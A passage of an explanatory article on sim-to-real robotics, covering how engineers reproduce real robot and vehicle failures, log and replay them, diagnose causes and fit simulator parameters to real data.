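# Correcting simulators with data from real-world failures

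## What a simulator is and how it can be wrong

Engineers train and test many robots, vehicles and software agents in simulators, which are programs that predict what a real system and its surroundings will do next. Simulated trials cost little, thousands can run in parallel, and a simulated fall damages no hardware. But every simulator simplifies reality, and some machines that do well in simulation fail in the real world. Engineers can use recordings of those failures to correct the simulator, retrain the machine and deploy it again.

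Adjusting a simulator's settings to reproduce a real failure does not always work. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) tried it on Digit, a two-legged humanoid from Agility Robotics. With a controller trained in simulation, the real robot fell over backward whenever they told it to walk backward. They found no simulator settings that made the simulated Digit fall the same way, and controllers retrained in the adjusted simulator still failed like the first. The same method worked on a smaller, four-legged robot with a spring tied to one hind leg, where less than five minutes of recordings cut the worst drift in a four-second walk from over two metres to under half a metre.

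### One step at a time

A simulator is a rule for taking one step. It starts from the present state of the world (joint angles, speeds, the positions of objects), an action, and a set of parameters such as masses and friction coefficients, and it gives the next state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, writes the rule in two halves:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_{\xi}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O_{\psi}(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

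Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\xi$ holds the physical parameters along with numerical settings such as the length of a time step. The sign $\sim$ means the next state is drawn from a probability distribution, so the rule can include chance. The second half covers the sensors. $o_t$ is the output of the cameras and joint encoders, and $\psi$ holds parameters such as lens properties, lighting and noise.

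The policy is whatever chooses $a_t$. It may be a hand-written controller, but in recent work it is usually a neural network, often one trained by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The same policy runs unchanged on the real machine, where the world replaces $P$ and $O$. A simulated episode also needs a set of starting situations to draw from and a rule for deciding whether the episode counts as a success.

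A reality gap is any difference between simulator and reality that changes how a policy behaves or scores. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. One is the error in the simulator's predictions, averaged over the states and actions that occur in reality. The other, which they call the performance gap, is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the average score of policy $\pi$. The performance gap can be small even if the simulator's physics is poor, because the policy is robust or because it fails in both settings. For example, a policy that makes the robot fall over immediately in both simulation and reality has a performance gap of zero.

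The prediction error also depends on which states it is averaged over. A retrained policy takes the robot into different states, so the error can grow even though the simulator hasn't changed.

### Where the gap can lie

*Physical AI* sorts the gaps between simulation and reality into four kinds: dynamics, observation, distribution and objective. It puts motors under dynamics and sensor delay under observation. The table below has a separate row for timing and actuation because a late command and a wrong friction coefficient need different fixes.

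| Where the gap lies | Typical symptom | Check | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Slipping, jamming, overshoot | Send identical commands to both and compare the motion | Fit the parameters or add the missing mechanism |
| Sensing | A correct plan, carried out in the wrong place | Compare sensor readings for matched states | Calibrate the sensors and model their noise |
| Timing and actuation | Late, jerky or weak movement | Measure the delay and the motors' response | Model the delay and the motors |
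| Mix of situations | Failures that cluster on certain objects or layouts | Break the results down by condition | Add the missing situations |
| Success rule | Simulated successes that fail in reality | Compare the rule's verdicts with physical outcomes | Rewrite the rule and relabel the data |

Two cases of bad dynamics show how much the kind of error matters. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a low-cost desktop arm and ran the same policies on matched layouts in simulation and on the real arm. One policy put an object into a plastic bin in nine of nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes the low real scores on bin tasks largely to the real bin being far lighter than the simulated one. The arm knocks it out of place, and an episode fails once the bin has moved half an inch. Correcting the simulated bin's mass would fix much of this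 mismatch.

In *PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed manipulation, the robot kept losing its grip on cardboard boxes. Real cardboard compresses and its edges round off, which lowers the effective friction and changes the direction of the contact forces. The simulator treats the box as rigid, so no choice of mass or friction will make it crumple. This crumpling is an unmodelled effect, meaning one that happens in reality but that no parameter setting can produce in the simulator.

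Sensing gaps are common with depth cameras, which often return no reading from shiny or transparent surfaces. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that many simulators compute depth from exact geometry. A policy may therefore learn to reach for a drinking glass using depth readings that the real robot's camera may not return.

In most simulators, a motor also instantly delivers any torque the policy commands. To measure the effect of this simplification, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, trained one walking policy with a default motor model and another with a model fitted to recorded joint motion. Over ten runs on the real robot, the policy trained with the fitted model travelled 46% farther on average, with 75% less unwanted turning.

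The mix of situations in a simulator can make a policy fail even when the physics is perfect. In Hickok's benchmark, one of the two best learned policies, running entirely in simulation, placed an object next to another in 72% of episodes when it had trained on those objects, but in 18% when the objects were of a class it had not trained on.

Success rules get less attention than they should. In an example from *Physical AI*, an insertion task counts as done once the part reaches the right depth, although a real part at that depth would not hold in its fixture. Time limits cause a similar problem. Hickok gives most tasks 30 seconds but stops the clock while a language-model agent computes, and the median real trial with that agent took 197 seconds. The same rule applies in simulation and in reality, so the scores are comparable, but someone waiting for the robot might not consider such a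 slow trial a success.

Small errors in any of these places tend to grow, because each action starts from wherever the last one left the machine. *Physical AI* cites a known bound for a policy that copies an expert. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, and each step's penalty is at most 1, the extra penalty over $T$ steps can be of order $T^2\epsilon$, so ten times as many steps can mean a hundred times the extra penalty.

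### The correction round

A correction round begins with a policy that has already trained in the simulator. The steps run roughly as follows.

1. Deploy the policy on the real system and record what happens, failures included.
2. Run the same policy in the simulator and compare the two sets of recordings.
3. Work out what accounts for the difference.
4. Change the simulator until it reproduces the real behaviour.
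5. Train the policy further in the changed simulator.
6. Deploy it again, and judge it on real trials that played no part in the correction.

Dao and Fern write the fourth step as an optimization, $\theta_1 = \arg\min_\theta C(D(\pi_0, \theta), D_{\text{hw}})$. This step takes the first policy $\pi_0$ and picks the simulator parameters $\theta$ that bring its simulated runs closest to its hardware runs. Dao and Fern would repeat the whole cycle until the discrepancy is small enough. They say the aim is a simulator that is accurate near the states the current policy visits, not everywhere.

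*Physical AI* gives a hypothetical example of the full correction process. Robots in office kitchens approach and grasp a drawer correctly, then stall. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot opens the drawer without trouble, so they suspect the simulated drawer is wrong. They pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulator lacks. They add both to the simulator and fit their strength. They then create new scenes with other handle positions and pull directions, retrain the policy, and test it on drawers it has not seen, at that site and elsewhere.

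That round changed the simulator's physics (the damper and the catch), the situations it contains (the new handles), and the policy. Papers about learning from failure often describe all three changes as one loop, but much of the published work changes only the situations and the policy. *F4R* (2026) reconstructs the conditions of a robot's failure in simulation, refines the policy there and redeploys it. *SPHINX* (2026) generates driving scenarios around a policy's diagnosed weaknesses and retrains the policy on them. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) describes a loop of evaluation, failure analysis, task resampling, data augmentation, training and re-evaluation, with no stage for correcting the physics.

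Such loops can help. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes one used for Spot, the company's commercial four-legged robot. When Spot falls and a physics simulator can reproduce the fall, engineers add the case to the training or test set and retrain. The company says that Spot now falls less often. But a loop with fixed physics only works on failures that its simulator can already represent. Digit's backward fall would never have entered Spot's loop, because Dao and Fern found no simulator setting that could reproduce it.

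### Training in a simulator and measuring with one

How much a simulator's errors matter depends on what people use it for. For training, a wrong simulator can serve well, provided that it is wrong in many different ways. This is the idea behind domain randomization, which varies the parameters from episode to episode while the policy learns:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi_\theta; \xi)\,]$$

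In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $p$ is the distribution from which the program draws values such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. A policy that scores well across the whole distribution cannot depend on any one value being right. Varying the scenes has a similar benefit. In one experiment described in *Physical AI*, policies trained on a set of generated scenes loosely resembling a real one succeeded in the real scene 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained on a single faithful copy.

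Randomization can fail because the real machine may lie outside the chosen ranges, as Kovalev and colleagues note. Ranges that are too wide produce overly cautious policies. Randomization also usually varies only the parameters the simulator already has, so varying the friction of a rigid box never produces a crumpled one. *RoboPSer* (2026), on robot hands that spin pens, fitted the actuators, delays and contact to real data and also randomized friction and delay. Even so, policies that went straight from simulation to the hand completed none of 50 trials on each of ten tasks.

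A simulator's errors matter more when it is used to estimate how often a finished policy will succeed, because they directly affect the estimate. Hickok ran five policies on 45 matched layouts, and all five did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One scored 56% in simulation and 24% in reality. The simulator did rank the five in the right order, which is enough for choosing between them, but five policies are a small sample. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found rank correlations between simulation and reality of only 0.18 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The match was worst on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact.

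Training and evaluating a system in the same simulator is also risky because training favors whatever scores well, including behavior that exploits the simulator's errors. The navigation agents in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) learned to slide along simulated walls, a shortcut that a real robot can't take. The correlation between their success in simulation and in reality was only 0.18.

A simulator can still be accurate for a particular robot and kind of motion. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) screened motions for a humanoid in simulation, then used the real robot to run 177 that had passed. The robot finished every motion standing, and its joints strayed from their targets by almost exactly the predicted amount.

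Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, think that varied, inaccurate simulators could help with measurement too. Their method uses a bank of such simulators to bet on each upcoming real trial, then averages the real results, giving more weight to trials with larger bets. They prove that this beats a plain average exactly when the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. Every result in that average comes from a real trial, so the simulators' errors can enter only through the weights. Fidelity matters again when simulated outcomes themselves go into the estimate. SureSim, for example, combines many simulated trials with a few paired real ones, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the extra simulated trials added no precision where the two sets of outcomes correlated poorly.

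Repeatedly correcting a simulator therefore raises three questions. Does each round bring the simulator closer to reality, when every new policy takes the machine into states that the last one never reached? How would engineers notice an effect that the simulator lacks if they can adjust only its existing parameters? And since some gap between the simulator and reality will remain after the last round, how does that gap affect a claim that the real system is safe when the claim rests partly on simulated trials?

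## Reproducing a real failure and locating its cause

Before engineers correct a simulator, they need to check that the simulator was the problem. A robot can also fail because of a loose cable, an overloaded computer or a situation that nobody thought to test, and correcting the simulator's friction coefficient would fix none of these. Engineers usually find the cause by reproducing the failure under controlled conditions and swapping real parts for simulated ones until it appears or disappears. How well this works depends mostly on what the robot recorded when it failed.

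### What the log must contain

A policy's next action depends on its inputs, when they arrived, the software, and what the software already held in memory. To replay a failure, engineers have to restore all of these. They also have to restore the surroundings if they want to see what the action led to.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with the time of capture | Nobody can rerun perception or tell a bad image from a bad decision |
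| The time each message reached each program | Late and dropped messages look normal |
| Clock offsets between devices | Timing errors pass for errors in the physics |
| Commands sent, plus measured motor positions and currents | A weak motor looks the same as a weak command |
| Internal state, such as position estimates, network memory and random seeds | The same inputs produce different actions |
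| Software version, network weights, settings and computer model | Engineers debug a program that the robot wasn't running |
| Object positions, weights, surfaces, lighting and the movements of people nearby | Guesses fill the rebuilt scene |

Clock offsets are easy to overlook, and their effect grows with speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the clocks on its camera and position sensor differ by 50 milliseconds. The log then places the car a metre from where it was when the camera took the picture. An estimate of tyre friction fitted to that log will partly reflect the clock error.

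A log can contain every camera image even though the software never used some of them. On the hardware test bench in *FaultGene* (2026), a sensor frame that arrives later than the perception software tolerates counts as a dropped frame. A log that records only capture times would show that frame as present and normal.

Random numbers matter more than they used to because many recent policies draw them at every step. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, builds each action from random noise. It can therefore grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next, from the same starting scene and instruction, as Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) point out in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Rerunning the exact action that failed requires the noise or the seed that generated it.

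The surroundings are the hardest thing to record because some of the properties that matter don't show up on camera. For example, a photograph wouldn't have shown how light the real bin in Hickok's benchmark was. Someone has to weigh the bin, preferably before it is replaced.

Engineers can recover part of the scene from the recordings. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) to rebuild a robot's workstation in a simulator. The agent adjusts object positions and contact parameters until a replay of the recorded arm movement matches the real camera views. This is a sensible way to build a training scene, but it is risky for diagnosis, because adjusting the contact physics before anyone knows why the robot failed may hide the cause. It is safer to fit only the object positions at first.

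### Open-loop replay

Open-loop replay requires the fewest resources. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the software and compare its outputs with the recorded ones, and the software's outputs do not affect the data it receives next. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019) describes an early case in which BlackBerry's QNX team drove a demonstration car around several cities, then replayed the recordings into the same object-detection software while the system sat idle in the lab.

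The first replay should use the unchanged software that was running when the failure occurred. The software should produce the same outputs as it did then. If it doesn't, either the log is missing something or the software doesn't always give the same outputs for the same inputs, and replaying a new version is of little use until someone knows which.

Robot software often behaves differently from one run to the next. Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages and each program reacts when a message arrives or a timer fires. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) lists several ways in which the order of events can change between runs. If two messages arrive at nearly the same time, the program handles whichever it picks up first. A long computation can delay a timer. Differences in startup delay also shift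 the programs' timers relative to one another.

In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a replay. They replayed one recording from a car's laser scanner 100 times on each of several processors, feeding it into a program that estimates the car's path by lining up successive scans. The error in the estimated path was the same every time on a fast desktop processor, but varied noticeably from run to run on an AMD EPYC and an Intel Xeon. A small ARM chip couldn't process the scans fast enough, so the estimate went completely wrong.

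To fix this, they load all the programs into one process, handle events in a fixed order, and advance the simulated clock only when no work is waiting. With these changes, every run gave the same result on every processor. In a separate test designed to be sensitive to the order of events, 600 runs across six processors ended in identical states.

Fixed-order replay suits engineers looking for a mistake in the program's logic, but it can hide an overload, as it did with the ARM chip's real failure. If that chip had been the robot's own computer, the engineers would have seen a healthy replay and looked for the cause elsewhere. Sagmeister and colleagues provide a way to add artificial delays to messages, but someone must first measure the delays on the real machine. In *One Behavior, Out of Order*, Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) instead have every program read its inputs and write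 its outputs at preset times, so that the application always behaves the same way for the same inputs.

Even a perfectly repeatable open-loop replay doesn't show the consequences of a driving model's actions. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two driving models score nearly the same overall in a responsive simulator, but one drives more aggressively and the other commits fewer infractions. Open-loop replay can't show this trade-off between progress and safety, because the log fixes the car's position along the route at every moment.

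### Real software and real computers

Engineers also choose how much of the real system to include in the test. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real control software runs on ordinary computers connected to a simulator. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts, most often the vehicle's or robot's own computer.

*Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes the hardware loop for a car. A simulator generates camera, laser and radar data, which an interface passes to the real control unit. The control unit sends steering and braking commands to simulated actuators, their response updates the simulated car, and the cycle repeats. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes NVIDIA's DRIVE Constellation, which splits the job between two servers. One renders the sensor data, and the other runs the complete, unmodified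 driving software on the same type of computer the car uses.

The same bench can play a recording. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests driving software at three levels. It first alters recorded sensor data offline, then replays recorded messages on the vehicle's hardware and alters them as they play, and finally does the same on the moving vehicle. The second level filters out alterations that take too long to compute in real time.

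To investigate a failure, engineers would replay the recorded incident on the same model of computer, at the original pace and with all the usual programs running. If overload caused the failure, the missed deadlines and dropped messages should recur. They may not if heat had slowed the processor during the incident, so the log should also include temperature.

The point where the recorded signal enters limits which faults a test can reproduce. If engineers inject messages downstream of the camera's driver software, they bypass the lens, the cable and the driver, so a fault in any of those can't appear. Injecting a signal at the computer's physical input tests the driver too, but not the camera.

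Engineers who suspect a particular fault can create it on purpose. The *FaultGene* bench delays timestamps, shifts the assumed position and angle of a sensor, and flips individual bits in the processor's registers. If a small sensor misalignment produces the same swerve as the real failure, misalignment is a good candidate for the cause. This isn't proof, because a late message might produce the same swerve.

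| Form of replay | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, ordinary computer | Perception errors, crashes, changes between software versions | Overload on the real computer, consequences of new actions |
| Open-loop, the robot's own computer | Missed deadlines, dropped messages, numerical differences between processors | Faults upstream of the injection point, consequences of new actions |
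| Closed-loop, software only | Bad decisions that build up over time, unstable control | Overload on the real computer, effects that the simulator lacks |
| Closed-loop, the robot's own computer | The same as software only, plus the effect of real delays on control | Effects that the simulator lacks, faults in parts left off the bench |

Closed-loop tests on real hardware also need a simulator that keeps up with real time. If the simulator renders too slowly, it sends messages late, and these delays can look just like the fault under investigation.

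### When the log stops being valid

Suppose a new version of the driving software brakes where the old one kept going. From then on, the car's position in the simulation no longer matches the recording. The car behind it only repeats its recorded path, so it drives into the braking car.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They rebuilt recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and had four driving models drive through them, once with log replay and once with responsive traffic. In log replay, the other cars repeated their recorded motion, while in responsive traffic they followed their recorded paths but braked when something blocked them. Across 656 pairs of runs, log replay produced 195 runs with collisions that were not the driving model's fault, and responsive traffic produced nine. Of the replay collisions, 98% were rear-end collisions, and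 only 6% followed hard braking by the model.

Collisions that were the model's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change small enough to be due to chance. So at least in these scenes, the log had added many false failures without hiding many real ones.

The result depends on a rough rule for fault. A collision counts against the driving model unless its car is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind, so a model that stops for no reason in a fast lane is never counted at fault. Li and colleagues also did not test whether their responsive cars drive like real people.

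Besides simulating traffic, the simulator has to draw views that no camera took once the car leaves its recorded path. *RECAST* (2026) kept the driving model and the background fixed and changed only how the simulator drew the other vehicles. The model avoided collisions in 22.2% of runs with one drawing method and in 63.0% with the other. An engineer who had only the first method would have blamed the driving model for many crashes caused by how the other vehicles were drawn.

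Li and colleagues deal with this by marking which moments of a simulated run deserve trust. They measure how well the driving model detects objects when the car is displaced sideways by a distance $\delta$, compared with no displacement:

$$\rho(\delta) = \frac{\text{detection accuracy at offset } \delta}{\text{detection accuracy at offset } 0}$$

A moment counts as trusted while $\rho$ is at least 0.9 and the car's heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one. For two of the driving models, UniAD and VAD, the limits were 3 metres and 2 metres. Across all four models, 78% of moments in the simulated runs were trusted. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions happened in a trusted moment, so the rendering may be responsible for more than a third of the apparent driving errors.

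Even the trusted moments need some caution, because both numbers in the ratio come from rendered images. UniAD's detection score fell from 0.380 on real images to 0.265 on images rendered from the original camera position, a loss of about 30% before the car moved sideways at all. Its driving score also halved when runs started 3 metres off the recorded path, even though its detection held up, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain the drop.

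A robot arm's log stops being valid for testing a new policy sooner than a car's does. If the new policy touches a cup a centimetre to the left of where the original policy did, the cup slides differently and every later image in the log is wrong. Closed-loop replay for manipulation therefore depends on simulated physics from the first contact onward.

Turning a driving log into a closed-loop scene requires an interface to the simulator, a map on which vehicles can plan routes, and a model of how other road users respond, according to *Dash2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds scenes from ordinary dashcam videos. A dashcam provides no map, so *Dash2Sim* matches the car's path to OpenStreetMap, a public map, which also provides an independent check on the reconstruction.

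*Cam2Sim* (2026) can run the same rebuilt scene in two modes, and it is good to use them in order. In the first, the car follows its recorded path exactly, so engineers can compare the rendered images with the real ones from the same viewpoints. In the second, the driving software controls the car. Engineers should run the original software before any new version, and the responsive traffic should then stay close to the log. If the simulated car behind brakes early and prevents a crash that really happened, the scene no longer reproduces that crash, however realistic it looks.

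### Failures that come and go

A rerun may also pass by chance. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, varied significantly even with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. Tests whose results change from run to run are called flaky, and estimates of how many there are differ widely.

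- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its driving tests flaky, depending on how it defined a failure.
- Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).
- Amini and colleagues, whom Valle and colleagues cite, found between 4% and 68% of tests flaky under one definition, and up to 74% in some set-ups under another.

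These figures come from different simulators and use different definitions, so nobody should apply them to a new system. They do show that a single rerun is weak evidence, whether or not the failure recurs.

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in $n$ runs is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

A failure that has a 20% chance of occurring in each run has about an 11% chance of not appearing in ten runs ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). Fourteen runs reduce the chance of missing it to below 5%. If the failure has only a 5% chance per run, it takes 59 runs to do the same. After 30 runs without a failure, a true rate of up to about 10% per run is still plausible.

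This works only if the runs are independent. A repeatable simulator with a fixed random seed produces the same run every time, so engineers should vary the seed and whatever was uncertain or random in reality, such as message delays and object positions within their measurement error.

Once a failure recurs in simulation, a shorter version of it is much easier to study. Valle and colleagues adapt delta debugging, a method that repeatedly shortens a failing test, keeping each cut only if the test still fails. They apply it to a small rover that drives off its marked course. The method starts the rover halfway along the route to the failure, then halfway along what remains, and so on. When the failure stops appearing, the method restores part of what it removed. In their example, the course has 20 waypoints and the rover fails at the seventeenth. The final test starts at the fourteenth.

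A flaky failure appears in only some runs, so one run can't show whether a shortened test still causes it. The method runs the original test 30 times and groups the failures by kind, because the same test can fail in more than one way. By default it picks the most common kind and accepts a shortened test only if repeated runs still produce it. The faster versions try most cuts with a single run and use the full set of repeats only for promising ones.

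The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals did, probably because unrelated randomness has less time to change the outcome of a shorter run. Reliability also depended on the number of repeats used in shortening. On one of the rover's courses, tests shortened with ten repeats reproduced the failure 56% of the time on average, compared with 100% for 30 repeats. The average search took about two hours with ten repeats, a little over three with 30, and twelve with 40, and going from 30 to 40 did not improve reliability.

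### Deciding what caused the failure

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple rule for sorting failures. The robot plans with a learned model that predicts the result of each action, for example that a cup will end up next to another cup. An action fails when its real result differs from the prediction. The system then rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator and performs the same action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator was right and the learned model had not been trained on enough similar cases. If the results differ, there is a gap between simulator and reality.

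In one example, the robot puts small capsules into cups and then moves the cups. The trained model had not learned that the capsules move with the cups. An ordinary physics simulator gets this right, so the remedy was more training data. On tasks of this kind, adding 20 simulated scenes built around the failure raised success in simulation from 11% to 86%, while adding 2,000 scenes that didn't target the failure raised it only to 16%.

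The rule assumes that nothing on the robot has broken, that nobody has disturbed the scene, and that the reconstruction is reasonably accurate. Huang, Alvina and colleagues rebuild objects as simple shapes with standard friction values for each type of object, and they acknowledge that a failure can end up in the wrong category if the reconstruction is poor. When they added noise to the robot's depth readings, the rebuilt scenes matched reality less well and the robot's success rate fell.

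A fuller procedure checks those assumptions first.

1. Inspect the robot and have it repeat a few standard movements. If it no longer moves as it did before the failure, suspect the hardware.
2. Replay the recorded inputs into the original software and compare the outputs with the log. If they differ, repeat the replay on the robot's own computer with the original arrival times. A mismatch that disappears there points to timing, overload or numerical differences. One that remains suggests that the log lacks something, such as a random seed.
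3. Rebuild the scene, leave the simulator's physics alone, and check the scene by replaying the recorded movement against the recorded images.
4. Put the original policy in control and run it many times from the recorded start.
5. If the policy fails in the same way, the simulator already contains the effect and the test set lacked the situation. Add the situation, with variations, to the tests and the training.
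6. If the policy doesn't fail, suspect the physics, the sensing, the timing, a hardware fault that the inspection missed, or the reconstruction itself. Swap recorded parts into the simulation one at a time to see which.

The fifth step requires the simulated robot to fail in the same way as the real one. A simulated robot might drop a cup because someone modeled the handle badly, while the real one dropped it because its fingers were wet. Engineers should compare the moment each run first goes wrong, as well as how it ends.

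Whether a failure recurs in simulation also depends on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows the same lane-keeping model on the same road in three simulators. The car reaches its destination in all three, but the run counts as a failure in two and a pass in the third. If a team were trying to reproduce a real failure on that road using only the third simulator, it would conclude that the simulator lacked the effect that caused the failure, while a team using either of the others might conclude that it had only been missing a test for this case.

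For the sixth step, a good first swap is to send the recorded commands to the simulated robot. If it moves differently from the real one, the physics, the motor model or the rebuilt scene is wrong. Small errors accumulate, so this test works only over short stretches, perhaps half a second, each starting from a recorded state. If the movements agree, engineers can show the policy a recorded image and the rendered image of the same moment. If the policy chooses different actions, the likely cause is the sensors or the rendering. Engineers can then add the measured delays to the simulation to check for timing errors.

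Bypassing a component can also help locate the cause. *LGSVL Simulator* (2020) can give a car's planning software the true positions of nearby objects instead of perception's output. If the simulated failure then disappears, the planner is probably fine and perception is the next place to look.

None of these swaps separates the possible causes perfectly. A cup may slide too far because friction is low, the cup is light or the table isn't level, and one recording may fit all three explanations. The best way to confirm a suspected cause is to change it on the real machine, keep everything else the same, and see whether the failure rate changes. Where that is too dangerous, the diagnosis should stay provisional.

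### Diagnosis by vision-language models

Reviewing recordings by hand is slow, so some systems first have a vision-language model review them. This kind of model takes images and text and replies in text. *F4R* selects the parts of a failed run where the camera images change most, arranges matching frames from two cameras in order, and asks the model to identify the earliest visible mistake. On its own robot, the diagnosis matched human labels in 69 of 80 failed runs on the first attempt. The cases it could not resolve involved slight camera shifts and changes in lighting.

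Accuracy was lower on ViFailback, a public collection of robot failures, where the best of several models identified the right cause 65.42% of the time. *F4R* describes two of the errors, and in both the model got the cause and the stage of the task wrong. In one, where a robot was handling a marker, human annotators placed the first mistake in the task plan, at frame 63. The model attributed the failure to the gripper's position at frame 130, when the marker landed on a rim. An engineer who trusted that answer might spend time changing the simulator's contact physics to fix a planning error. In the other case, the model placed the mistake too early, in the plan at frame 50, while the annotators placed it in the gripper's position at frame 175.

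The list of causes a model can choose from also limits its diagnosis. *F4R*'s standard list covers object position, contact stiffness, friction, lighting, background, camera viewpoint and clutter. It doesn't include late messages, overloaded processors or worn motors, and video alone would seldom reveal these. A model that must choose from this list may therefore attribute a delayed command to friction. It would have a better chance of identifying such faults if it had message times and motor currents as well as video, and if the list included them.

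*F4R* tests each diagnosis by running the original policy in the rebuilt scene and its variations. It accepts the diagnosis only if the policy succeeds in at most 70% of those runs. Otherwise it diagnoses the failure and rebuilds the scene again. After three rejections, it stops looking for a specific cause and varies the scene broadly. This test catches reconstructions that are too easy, but not those that are hard for the wrong reason. If the policy kept failing because a cup was badly rebuilt, for example, the diagnosis would still be accepted.

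## Fitting the simulator's parameters to real data

When the tests on a failed run point to the simulator's physics, the cheapest repair is to keep its equations and change the numbers in them. Control engineers call this system identification: estimating a model's parameters from measured inputs and outputs. Dao and Fern's formula for the fitting step is one case of a more general problem:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_k d\big(\tau_k^{\text{real}},\, \tau_k^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big)$$

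Here $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th run, $d$ measures the distance between a real run and its simulated copy, and $\Theta$ is the set of allowed parameter values. The engineers choose the runs, the distance and the allowed values, and a bad choice of any of these can give a wrong answer even when the computer finds the exact minimum.

### A perfect fit with the wrong friction

Suppose a wheeled robot is travelling at 5 metres per second when its computer sends the command to brake. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. Then the wheels lock, and the robot slides to a stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. With speed $v$, delay $t_d$, friction $\mu$ and gravity $g$, the stopping distance is

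$$D = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = 5(0.2) + \frac{25}{2(0.5)(9.81)} = 1.00 + 2.55 = 3.55 \text{ m}$$

In the simulator the brakes act instantly, so the first term is missing. To make the simulated robot stop in 3.55 metres as well, the engineers solve $\mu = 25/(2 \times 9.81 \times 3.55)$ and get 0.36. The fitting error is zero, but the fitted friction coefficient is 28% too low.

The low friction makes up for the missing delay, but only at this speed. If the engineers recorded only the stopping distance, they could not detect the problem from the fit.

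### Choosing what to compare

One-step prediction error is the simplest distance to compute. For each moment in the log, the engineers put the simulator into the recorded state, apply the recorded action, and compare the simulated next state with the real one. Errors have no time to build up, but the method needs the full state at every moment. The effect of a wrong parameter over one short step may also be smaller than the sensor noise.

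Whole-trajectory error is the difference between the recorded path and the path the simulator produces when it is started once and given all the recorded commands. It captures effects that build slowly. However, small errors also accumulate, and on a robot that balances they can soon make the two paths very different even if the parameters are nearly right.

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, take an intermediate approach, cutting each recording into clips and restarting the simulator from the real state at the start of each. On a jumping task, clips of random length between 0.05 and 2 seconds worked better than any fixed length they tried. Short clips missed slow effects, and long ones became unstable.

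The third option is to compare distributions, ignoring the order of events. Dao and Fern collect all the values that one joint's angle took during the real runs, sort them, do the same for the simulated runs, and average the absolute differences between the two sorted lists. This is the Wasserstein distance in one dimension. They repeat this for every joint, and for speeds and actions as well as angles. The two sets of runs need the same commands, but they don't need matching starting positions or synchronized clocks.

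The choice matters most when the simulator lacks something. The table fits the delay-free simulator to the same braking run in four ways.

| What the fit compares | Fitted friction | What the simulated robot then does |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 0.36 | Stops in the right place, 0.2 seconds late |
| Change in speed at each step | 0.42 | Stops at the right time, half a metre short |
| Position at every moment until the real robot stops | 0.32 | Stops almost half a metre too far |
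| Distribution of speeds until the robot stops | Any value | Depends on the value chosen |

None of these gives 0.5. The result in the last row arises because a robot that slows at a constant rate spends equal time at every speed between 5 and 0, whatever the friction. Comparing speeds without regard to time therefore gives no information about friction. Recording for a fixed four seconds would help, because the share of time the robot spends at rest does depend on friction.

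Comparing distributions suits a walking robot, which repeats its movements, better than it suits a single stop. Dao and Fern tested this using one simulator in place of the real robot, so they knew the true values of six joint parameters. With clean data, comparing moment by moment recovered these values almost exactly, while comparing distributions overestimated one joint's friction by 16%. The researchers then added random torques and shifted the logs in time by 0.02 to 0.1 seconds.

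| Average parameter error | Least noise | Medium noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint readings, moment by moment | 15% | 41% | 86% |
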